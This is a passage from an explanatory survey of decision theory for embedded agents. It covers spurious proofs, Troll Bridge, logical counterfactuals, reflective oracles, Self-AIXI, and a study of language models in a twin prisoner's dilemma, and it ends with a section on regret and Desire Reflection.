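The program above may look rigged, because a proof can only make it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer agent that acts on the first proof it finds about what both acts yield. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the payoffs are easy to work out from the code. But someone could replace the universe with a program that always pays the same amounts and is much harder to analyse. Proving the payoffs from the code would then take a long proof, while the spurious proof would stay short because it doesn't depend on those details, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

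An agent might instead be uncertain about its act because its hardware could fail. The other act then has a defined value, but that value may be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it went right, it would expect to be insane and to suffer other harm as a result. If that is why it goes left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

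Forcing the agent to try each act now and then gives it real experience, but an act can have different results as a rare accident than as a policy. In an example of Demski and Garrabrant's, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may forgive one unpredictable theft, so the experiment makes stealing look profitable, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a policy.

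The right answer to the five-and-ten problem is obvious to an outside observer, who can put a different program in the agent's place and see that it gets $10. But to do this, the observer must first divide the universe into the agent and everything else. The agent has only the whole universe, which includes its own program, and it can't observe that division. People choosing between two banknotes rarely have this trouble, and nobody has fully explained what they do differently.

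### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Another way to stop spurious proofs is the "chicken rule". If the agent proves that it will not perform an act, it performs that act immediately. As long as its logic is consistent, it can never prove that it will not perform an act, since performing the act would make the proven statement false.

The rule breaks the argument in the five-and-ten problem at step 2. A proof of P no longer guarantees that the agent outputs 5, because the agent might first have proved that it won't output 10, and the rule would then make it output 10. To exclude this, the agent would have to prove that its logic is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So it can't prove that P would be true if provable, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove P.

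*Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski that credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which this kind of agent fails for a new reason. The agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that Peano arithmetic, the agent's logic, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and staying off it is worth 0. The agent looks for proofs of what each act yields and picks the act with the highest payoff it can prove. It reasons as follows:

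1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. Given its program, it must also have proved that crossing leads to something better.
3. Since it does cross, arithmetic now proves two different payoffs for the same event, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

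By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, so it stays off the bridge. If arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the agent could have crossed safely.

Demski doesn't object to the agent's choice not to cross in this version, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong, since it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

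A second version uses an agent that can weigh risks by assigning probabilities, with a probability of zero for anything its logic refutes. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, which is the chicken rule in another form. If its probability of not crossing is zero, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose again that the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. The expected utility of crossing is then −10, so the agent could cross only because of the first rule, in which case the bridge would explode, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

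The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. If the explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only 0.000001, an agent that was 99% sure of its own consistency ought to value crossing at about 9.9. This agent would still refuse, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Having the agent regularly cross at random as an experiment doesn't help if the troll counts that as a dumb reason. Demski reports that a learner that also studies proofs might cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, then find the argument and never cross again. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't study proofs, so the argument doesn't affect it, and it keeps crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well.

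A commenter found the agent's reasoning perfectly sane. To cross, the agent would first have to prove that crossing was a good idea, and so prove that it was consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid the move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. He thinks Troll Bridge is a better test of EDT than the Smoking Lesion, because the agent in Troll Bridge treats its own act as a symptom of something wrong with itself.

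The example poses a dilemma for designers of such agents. Without the chicken rule or something like it, spurious proofs return, and they arise in far more ordinary situations than trolls do. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an earlier form of the problem, in which one act yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the alternative yields 5. The post presents this as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths could help identify genuine logical counterfactuals.

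### What makes a logical counterfactual correct

Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a correct account of logical counterfactuals, comparable to Pearl's account of causal ones. On this view, the agent in the five-and-ten problem has got a fact wrong, and a future theory will explain which one.

By 2021, Demski had come to think this was the wrong thing to look for. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he compares the search to trying to invent probability theory by asking what everyone should believe. Probability theory progressed by leaving that question open and asking only which combinations of beliefs are coherent. Similarly, an agent's views about what would follow from its acts could be basic beliefs of its own, subject to a few constraints. One constraint is that if the agent performs an act, whatever it thought would follow must in fact follow, so the agent can test these beliefs by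 acting on them.

This blocks the argument in Troll Bridge. Even if the agent proves the sentence "if I cross, I get −10", it can still believe that crossing would be worth 10 and act on that belief. The proof would therefore no longer guarantee that the agent crosses only if it malfunctions.

Demski argues, however, that this freedom leaves an agent open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, whenever its counterfactual expectation (what it thinks an act would bring) differs from its conditional expectation (what it expects given that it performs the act). Avoiding the Dutch book pushes the agent back towards EDT, which fails at Troll Bridge. To avoid both problems, he proposes making the two expectations agree in every real situation but letting them differ inside a supposition. For example, both might start at 10 for crossing. When the agent supposes that it has proved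 crossing to be bad, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10. Within the supposition, it still crosses, and the bridge holds. The argument that crossing is bad therefore fails, so the proof doesn't exist, and the conditional expectation can remain at 10 in reality.

The example shows that such beliefs are possible, but not how an agent would come to have them. An agent that believed in a payoff of 10 regardless of the evidence would cross this bridge, but it would also cross bridges that really were dangerous. Demski wants constraints strong enough to make the two expectations converge as the agent learns, yet weak enough to let the agent ignore the troublesome proof. He had not yet constructed a theory that does this.

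Taylor thinks agents can do without logical counterfactuals. She begins with a robot that learns its source code is A, feels free to do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X in that situation. If the robot insists that it could have done Y, it seems committed to a world in which A outputs Y, which would be incoherent.

Her first alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what it believes follows from each act and choose the one with the best guaranteed result. These conditionals are useful only while it is choosing, because once it knows that it did X, every sentence beginning "if I did Y" is vacuously true. This makes it difficult for one agent to judge another's choice, since an observer with more computing power may already know what the other will choose. Spurious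 proofs also remain a danger, because the robot can become certain of its act too early.

In her second alternative, which she came to prefer, the robot's source code depends on its policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. If the robot were to do Y, its code would have to be something other than A, perhaps B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This makes the supposed world coherent, because the robot didn't have the code it thought it had and the programmers must have written something different. This resembles Leong's raw counterfactuals, which replace the agent from the start. Code A isn't part of the supposition, so a proof about what A outputs doesn't affect it, and Taylor says the chicken rule becomes unnecessary.

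In the comments, Demski objected that these coherent worlds may be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always yielded 10 while going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right even after all that experience. Such programs might be most common in worlds where going right usually yields 100. The agent would then go right, although nothing it knows about the actual path supports this.

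Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger program, one that perfectly maximises going left and yet goes right. She argued that it is easier to believe an agent that goes right isn't maximising going left. She conceded that unusual choices would then be evidence about what kind of process produced the agent, which makes the problem similar to the Smoking Lesion. Demski found her idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in cases like his. Taylor doesn't present it as a finished theory. She argues that logical incoherence limits any theory of logical counterfactuals, and that her approach has no such limit in principle.

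### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in the post *On Functional Decision Theory*. Several concern FDT's impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

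To avoid this, the agent has to stop some inferences. But it presumably still believes the axioms of arithmetic while it supposes that its function has a different output, and those axioms imply that the function doesn't have that output. The agent is then certain of the premises but not of the conclusion, so its degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from conditions on preference, applies to their theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that beliefs stay coherent under a supposition.

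It is also unclear how much else should change. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. When the agent supposes that FDT recommends A in the first, should it still assume that FDT recommends B′ in the second? If not, an act could look good because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses A. Agents of that kind could exist, so this supposition isn't impossible. It is close to Taylor's second alternative, and would face Demski's worry about what the world would be like if one were such an agent.

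Defenders of FDT often answer that CDT has the same defect, because it asks the agent to imagine its body taking one box while its decision function outputs "two boxes". Schwarz denies this. When he considers what would happen if the agent took one box, he imagines its decision function outputting "one box" as well. Lewis's version of CDT, for instance, needs no impossible worlds.

*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 LessWrong post, develops Schwarz's complaint. A predictor rarely runs exactly the agent's program, so to apply FDT, one has to know whether the predictor's output would also be different if the agent's were. The post argues that no fact settles this. Its example is two calculators that differ only in that one shows a minus sign wherever the other doesn't. It seems arbitrary whether to say they run the same algorithm.

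One commenter answered that the agent doesn't need to decide which algorithms are the same. It can assume that its own program outputs "one box" and see what it can infer about the predictor, just as someone can work out one calculator's display from the other's. This handles the minus signs well. But this way of evaluating acts is the one that fails in the five-and-ten problem, so the agent needs some way to tell useful inferences from spurious ones. Another commenter pointed out that "closest possible world" and "intervention" are hard to define too. They are, but people can intervene on physical things and compare the results, while nobody can do an experiment in which 6288 + 1048 has a different sum.

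Schwarz also rejects what FDT recommends. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody else will ever learn how you responded. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably not have approached someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is insane once the blackmailer has already approached you. FDT's recommendation depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. If she approaches only people she expects to pay, and is right with probability r, then people who refuse face ruin with probability 1 − r and people who pay lose $1 with probability r. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better on average only when r is above 0.999999, and FDT would recommend paying when r is lower.

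A commenter replied that if the blackmailer never errs, a follower of FDT will never be in this position, so the case can't count against the theory. If she does err, the commenter argued, refusing still prevents blackmail more often than it turns out badly. Schwarz had fallible predictors in mind. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he would rather compare how well theories do in a given decision problem, however it arose. He adds that a designer could get much the same benefits from an agent that follows CDT but has different desires. For example, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission won't pay a blackmailer, and twins who care about each other will cooperate.

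It is harder to defend FDT by pointing to average success in Schwarz's case of Procreation. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not at all. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Its followers end up miserable, while followers of CDT do not have children and are happier. The commenter argued that the case becomes inconsistent when traced back through the generations, because the first ancestor to face the choice had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that his version avoids contradiction because it allows for exceptions, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT does better in this case.

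Some writers think the two sides are answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the dispute to different ideas of what decision theory is for. A designer deciding which program to build can compare two programs without imagining that either gives an output it doesn't give. But FDT is also meant as a procedure for the finished program to follow, and that program has to evaluate outputs it will never produce.

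## Predicting yourself without contradiction

An agent that knows its own program may need to predict itself, because other agents' behaviour can depend on what they expect it to do. Running the program to see what it outputs fails if the program also uses this method, because each copy starts another and none of them finishes. No other method can always give the right answer either, because a program could use the method to predict whether it will output 0 or 1 and then output the other, making the prediction wrong.

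The same problem can arise when two agents predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's code. If the first player will definitely play heads, the second can predict this and play tails. But the first can predict that too, and will play tails instead. So no pair of definite moves is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

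### An oracle that may answer at random

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, O. A question to O consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if, for every M that is certain to stop with an output of 0 or 1:

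- O answers 1 (yes) if M's probability of outputting 1 is above p.
- O answers 0 (no) if that probability is below p.
- O may answer either way, at random, if the probability is exactly p.

M may consult O too, so the oracle's answers have to be correct about programs whose behaviour depends on those answers.

Let M be the contrary program, which queries O on whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half and then outputs the opposite of O's answer. If O answers 1 with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

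- If 1 − x is above 0.5, O has to answer 1 every time. Then x is 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is below 0.5, O has to answer 0 every time. Then x is 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly 0.5, O may answer at random, and x = 0.5 is consistent.

So the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.5, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.5. These values depend on the question the program asks. If it asked about 0.7 instead, then by the same reasoning it would output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.3.

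The opposite problem arises when a program queries O with the first question and outputs O's answer, because more than one answer is consistent. If O always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, as is answering 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The definition does not determine which of these three O gives.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

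Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one oracle can deal with all contrary and obliging programs at once, even though these programs can refer to one another in endlessly complicated ways. We can picture a candidate oracle as two infinite lists. One gives the probability of answering 1 for every question, and the other gives the probability of outputting 1 for every program.

Each list determines what the other should be. If a program is about to toss a coin, its probability of outputting 1 must be the average of the probabilities for the two states it could be in after the toss. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the chance of each answer, which the first list gives. The entries in the first list must be 1 where the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p, 0 where it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 where the two are equal. A pair of lists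 that stays the same when each is recalculated from the other gives a reflective oracle.

Brouwer's theorem, which guaranteed equilibria within one agent's deliberation, requires a rule without jumps, but here the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's probability passes p. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers rules that permit several outputs for the same input. This theorem still applies when a rule jumps, provided the rule permits every value in between at the jump. The oracle's rule meets this condition because the oracle can randomise when the probability equals p.

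### Players as parts of each other's world

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that follow CDT. Such an agent has two acts, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1. It also has a program W(a) that simulates the world with the agent's act replaced by a. From this they define a comparison program E, which outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

On average, this is above one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and performs the act whose number the oracle returns.

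In their example, act 0 brings $20 and act 1 brings $15. If utility is dollars divided by 20, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. The agent avoids the error in the five-and-ten problem because its designers supplied W, so it never has to prove what would follow from an act it won't perform. The oracle predicts what programs do, but it provides no theory of logical counterfactuals.

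The simulated world can contain other agents who consult the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Heads wins for the first player with probability h₂ and tails with probability 1 − h₂, so the first player's comparison program outputs 1 (for heads) with probability h₂. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − h₁. If h₁ were above one half, the second player would always choose tails, so the first would too, making h₁ equal to 0. If h₁ were below one half, the second player would always choose heads, so the first would too, making h₁ equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so h₁ must be one half, and by the same reasoning so must h₂.

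This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that such agents are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective about their comparison programs. Game theory normally starts from a list of players and treats them differently from everything else, but here the players are ordinary parts of the world. The randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle.

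The converse of the theorem is also true: every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. In the earlier game, the agent and its copy each get 2 if both press left and 1 if both press right. One oracle makes them both press left, another makes them both press right, and with a third, each presses left with probability 1/3. In Skyrms's model, an agent's initial hunch could determine which equilibrium it reached, but here the choice of oracle determines it before anyone deliberates. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

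Since these agents follow CDT, two of them will also defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, even if they run the same program. Consistent prediction alone therefore doesn't lead agents to cooperate.

### Priors with a grain of truth

These agents already know which programs they face. Most players have to learn how their opponents behave, starting from a prior, the credences they hold before seeing any evidence. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally given its beliefs and has a prior that contains a grain of truth. This means roughly that the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

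This is hard to arrange when the other players reason in the same way. A player might consider only a certain class of strategies possible and work out the best response to its beliefs about them. That response is often more complicated than any strategy in the class, so an opponent who reasons the same way will use a strategy the player had ruled out. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

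*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects an opponent from this class should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and defect from then on. That best response is also in the class. But if one adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer always in the class.

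Their solution is the class of everything a program with a reflective oracle can compute. A player can form a weighted average of all the programs in the class, and the average is also in the class. So is the best response to it, because the player can use the oracle to compare acts, as before. Without an oracle, this would fail, because no program can predict every program.

Earlier authors had proved that several reasonable conditions on such a class can't all hold at once. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain that the new class violates John Nachbar's assumption that for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the first might make. A strategy based on the contrary program is a counterexample. In round t, it uses the oracle to find what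 the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one eventually makes a move this strategy would never make.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had raised another difficulty. A player who maximises expected utility has a reason to randomise only if two acts tie exactly. Small random changes to the payoffs would reduce the probability of an exact tie to zero, so the players in Matching Pennies would stop randomising and fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it excludes arbitrary changes of this kind. They add that the oracle also determines the behaviour assigned to programs that never stop. These programs carry some weight in the players' beliefs, so the oracle can adjust those beliefs until the two acts tie. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the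 players' understanding of each other depend on an oracle that balances their beliefs exactly.

Wyeth and colleagues also complete the earlier proof. Leike and colleagues had said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to their class, but they had not constructed the necessary class of strategies, and they thought every player had to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues construct the class and show that players do not need this knowledge. When such players know the game, their play almost surely comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays there. In repeated Matching Pennies, for example, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

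A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe a game of Matching Pennies in which the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and would do better by responding to the pattern. But each player's prior assigns a very high probability to getting zero reward forever after any departure from its routine, so neither departs and neither discovers the mistake.

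Thompson sampling avoids this. A player who uses it picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its current credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes the player try actions that a strict maximiser of expected utility would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that, in any game a program can compute, if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing an almost optimal response approaches 1. However, players learn only about the situations they reach, so their beliefs about other situations can remain wrong.

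### Answers that settle eventually

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a contrary program could, instead of consulting the oracle, compute the probability that the oracle would answer 1 about it. The program could then output 0 if this probability was at least one half and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, but the program would do the opposite of what that answer implied.

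Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right answer. Their program assigns rounded answers to the first few questions on a list and checks them by running the relevant programs for a limited number of steps. It then adds another question and refines the rounding. If it cannot extend its answers consistently, it goes back and tries different ones. The answers eventually settle, but an observer cannot tell when they have. The theory can therefore be approximated in principle, but an agent cannot count on having a reliable prediction by a deadline.

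The players also need to share one oracle, since different oracles can answer the same questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit this assumption is hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might hold for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for one agent predicting itself, which can use the same oracle for its own behaviour and its surroundings.

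Real agents also face logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what follows from things they already know. Someone can know the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a large number is prime. An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't need credences like this about any program that is sure to stop, because it can find the program's probabilities as precisely as it likes by asking the oracle about different values of p. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that perfect deduction is unrealistic and treat it as a first approximation. Their theory therefore provides no guidance for agents that have read their own program but haven't yet worked out what they will do, such as the agents that search for proofs about themselves.

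### Self-AIXI

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by working out the best act at every future step. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that replaces planning with self-prediction. Its self-model predicts its later acts, much as its environment model predicts its observations. At each step, it chooses the act with the highest expected reward, assuming its later acts follow the self-model's predictions.

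Suppose attending the first day of a course lowers an agent's utility by 3, and attending the second day as well raises it by 10. An agent that plans will attend both days and gain 7. Self-AIXI values attending the first day at 10r − 3, where r is its credence that it will also attend the second, so it attends the first day only if r is above 0.3. Wyeth and colleagues think this describes people too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

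To learn, the self-model needs a grain of truth about the agent, which means it must give some weight to the policy the agent actually follows. But that policy depends on the self-model. Catt and colleagues assumed that the self-model's class of policies includes the agent's policy, but gave no example of a class for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues proved that it holds for the class of policies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains a self-model that gives weight to every policy in the class, and it also contains the policy of the agent that uses this self-model.

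This doesn't prove that Self-AIXI ends up acting as well as AIXI. Catt and colleagues' argument for that also needs a condition called "reasonable off-policy", and Wyeth and colleagues say nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets it. The course illustrates why situations the agent avoids might cause trouble. If r starts too low, the agent stays home and may never find out whether it would have gone back on the second day.

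The value of r also depends on whether the agent treats its present act as evidence about itself. Suppose its credence is 0.2 that it is an agent that attends everything and 0.8 that it is one that attends nothing. If it updates on attending the first day, it becomes certain that it attends everything, so r is 1 and attending is worth 7. If it doesn't update, r stays at 0.2 and attending is worth −1. Wyeth and colleagues define Self-AIXI to update in this way. They point out that one formula in Catt and colleagues' paper omits the update, probably by mistake, and would make the agent "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist instead of an evidential decision theorist". Two agents with the same self-model can therefore follow different decision theories, depending on when they update on the act they are considering.

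### Acts as evidence about similar agents

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the environment, so its acts are evidence about its own later acts but not about what other agents are like. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine the two models. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings, so what an agent learns about itself can change what it believes about others.

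Suppose such an agent faces a similar agent in Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent has a credence of 0.45 that both will cooperate, 0.45 that both will defect, and 0.05 in each mixed outcome. The probability that the other cooperates is therefore 0.9 given that the agent cooperates and 0.1 given that it defects. Cooperating has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so the agent cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about the other separate from its own choice would put the probability of the other's cooperation at 0.5 in both cases. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

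Meulemans and colleagues argue that such correlations should be expected. Agents may share an origin, as copies of one program do, or may independently arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. The prior over universes also favours similarity, because it gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one that uses two unrelated programs. This gives the agent some reason to expect a correlation before it has seen anything, but not necessarily enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If the other agent is equally likely to match either choice, cooperation is worthwhile under these payoffs only when the probability of a match is above 0.75.

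Reflective oracles also solve the grain-of-truth problem for these agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach "subjective embedded equilibria", rather than the Nash equilibria that Fallenstein and colleagues' agents reach. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts are correlated with everyone else's. The idea builds partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium based on the real similarities between agents, but their convergence result is for the subjective kind. An agent that always cooperates with its copy never sees what would happen if it defected, so it could keep a mistaken belief about that.

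The mathematics of self-prediction is compatible with both EDT and CDT. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents simulate what happens when their act is replaced with another, so identical twins defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues' agents use the same kind of oracle but update on the act as evidence, so identical twins cooperate.

### Telling language models they are alike

Many AI systems are copies of the same language model, a program trained to predict text, so the twin prisoner's dilemma can arise in practice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models cooperate more when told that their partner resembles them. The researchers gave nine models the rules of a single prisoner's dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. The prompt also stated that the partner had the same information and that its decision-making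 was X% similar to the model's own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The researchers collected ten answers for each condition, and each answer could be a probability of cooperating.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the similarity score, the results were:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, then rising, with full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
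| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every score, with a slow rise |

Kundu and colleagues also used another model to classify the models' written reasoning. Concern for the model's own payoff was common throughout, and concern for the total payoff was rare. At high scores, up to 96% of the reasoning argued that "we think alike, so we will choose alike". GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker and defected on causal grounds. Several other models treated the score as the probability X that the partner would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. On that assumption, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. A few models assumed that the partner would otherwise make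 the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75%.

The researchers propose an equilibrium concept that fits much of this behaviour. Let b be the chance that your partner switches strategy if you do. If you are both cooperating, switching to defection is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, which is less than the 2 you get by cooperating when b is above 0.5. Adding 3 points to what each player gets when the other cooperates lowers this threshold to 0.2, and adding 7 lowers it to about 0.11. When the researchers made these changes, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. These models therefore responded to the payoffs as well as to the word "similar".

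The models paid less attention to where the score came from. In some prompts, the score was supposedly based on a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how a partner will choose. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores anyway. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

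Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with measured ones for five of the models. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, were low, and the average payoff was 1.016, close to the 1 for mutual defection. When the models judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.623. With scores based on agreement on a set of moral questions, the average payoff was 1.728. An evidential reasoner has grounds to cooperate only if the score is evidence of what its partner will do in this game, and the models often cooperated without checking whether it was.

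## Whether a theory approves of its own choices

An agent can correctly predict its own choice and still dislike it. For example, an agent that follows CDT and will face Newcomb's problem next week may foresee that it will take both boxes and leave with $1,000, and wish it were going to decide differently. Critics treat this wish as an objection to CDT, but whether they are right depends on what the agent regrets.

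### Regret and hindsight

LessWrong's *Reflective Inconsistency* defines the term as a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves about what the earlier self should have done, given only what it knew then. For example, someone pays $5 on Tuesday for a coin toss that returns $6 on heads. The toss is worth $3 on average, so on Wednesday the person may conclude it was a bad bet, even after winning. Someone who regrets the bet only because the coin landed tails is not reflectively inconsistent, because they wish they had known more but don't fault their earlier reasoning.

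Yudkowsky applies the term to ways of deciding instead of single acts. A way of deciding is reflectively inconsistent if someone who uses it wishes they had a different one. A typical two-boxer is inconsistent only on Yudkowsky's definition, because she thinks that taking both boxes was correct given what she knew, but wishes she had been a one-boxer when the predictor examined her.

### Arntzenius's no-regret principle

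Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He turns this maxim into an equation, which he calls Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁ and Des₂ are how desirable the agent finds X at an earlier and a later time, and E₁ is the agent's expectation at the earlier time. Someone breaks the rule if she would pay 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. Arntzenius relies on a weaker version, which forbids such reversals only when they come from learning something. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and values, has learned more than you have, and may tell you only what to do. He argues that you should follow the friend's advice, and that your better-informed later self is in the same position.

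Arntzenius tests EDT by having Mary play a small Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Box A holds $10 or nothing, and box B holds $1. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees the contents of the boxes before the game-master acts on her choice. By then she is no longer certain what she typed. While typing, she values A alone at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and both boxes at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. If she then sees that A is empty, both boxes are worth $1 and A alone nothing. If she sees $10 in A, both are worth $11 and A alone $10. So as she types "A", she knows she will soon wish she had typed "both".

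A follower of EDT can object to how Arntzenius takes the average. Mary thinks a full box is much more likely if she picks A. Given that she picks A, A's later value averages 0.9 × $10 = $9. Given that she picks both, the later value of both averages 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. These are the values she started with, so her desires don't drift if she averages this way. Desire Reflection instead uses one set of probabilities for both acts, as CDT does. Mary can still foresee that she will regret her choice, but EDT's defenders can say that looking into the boxes removed the evidence that made A attractive.

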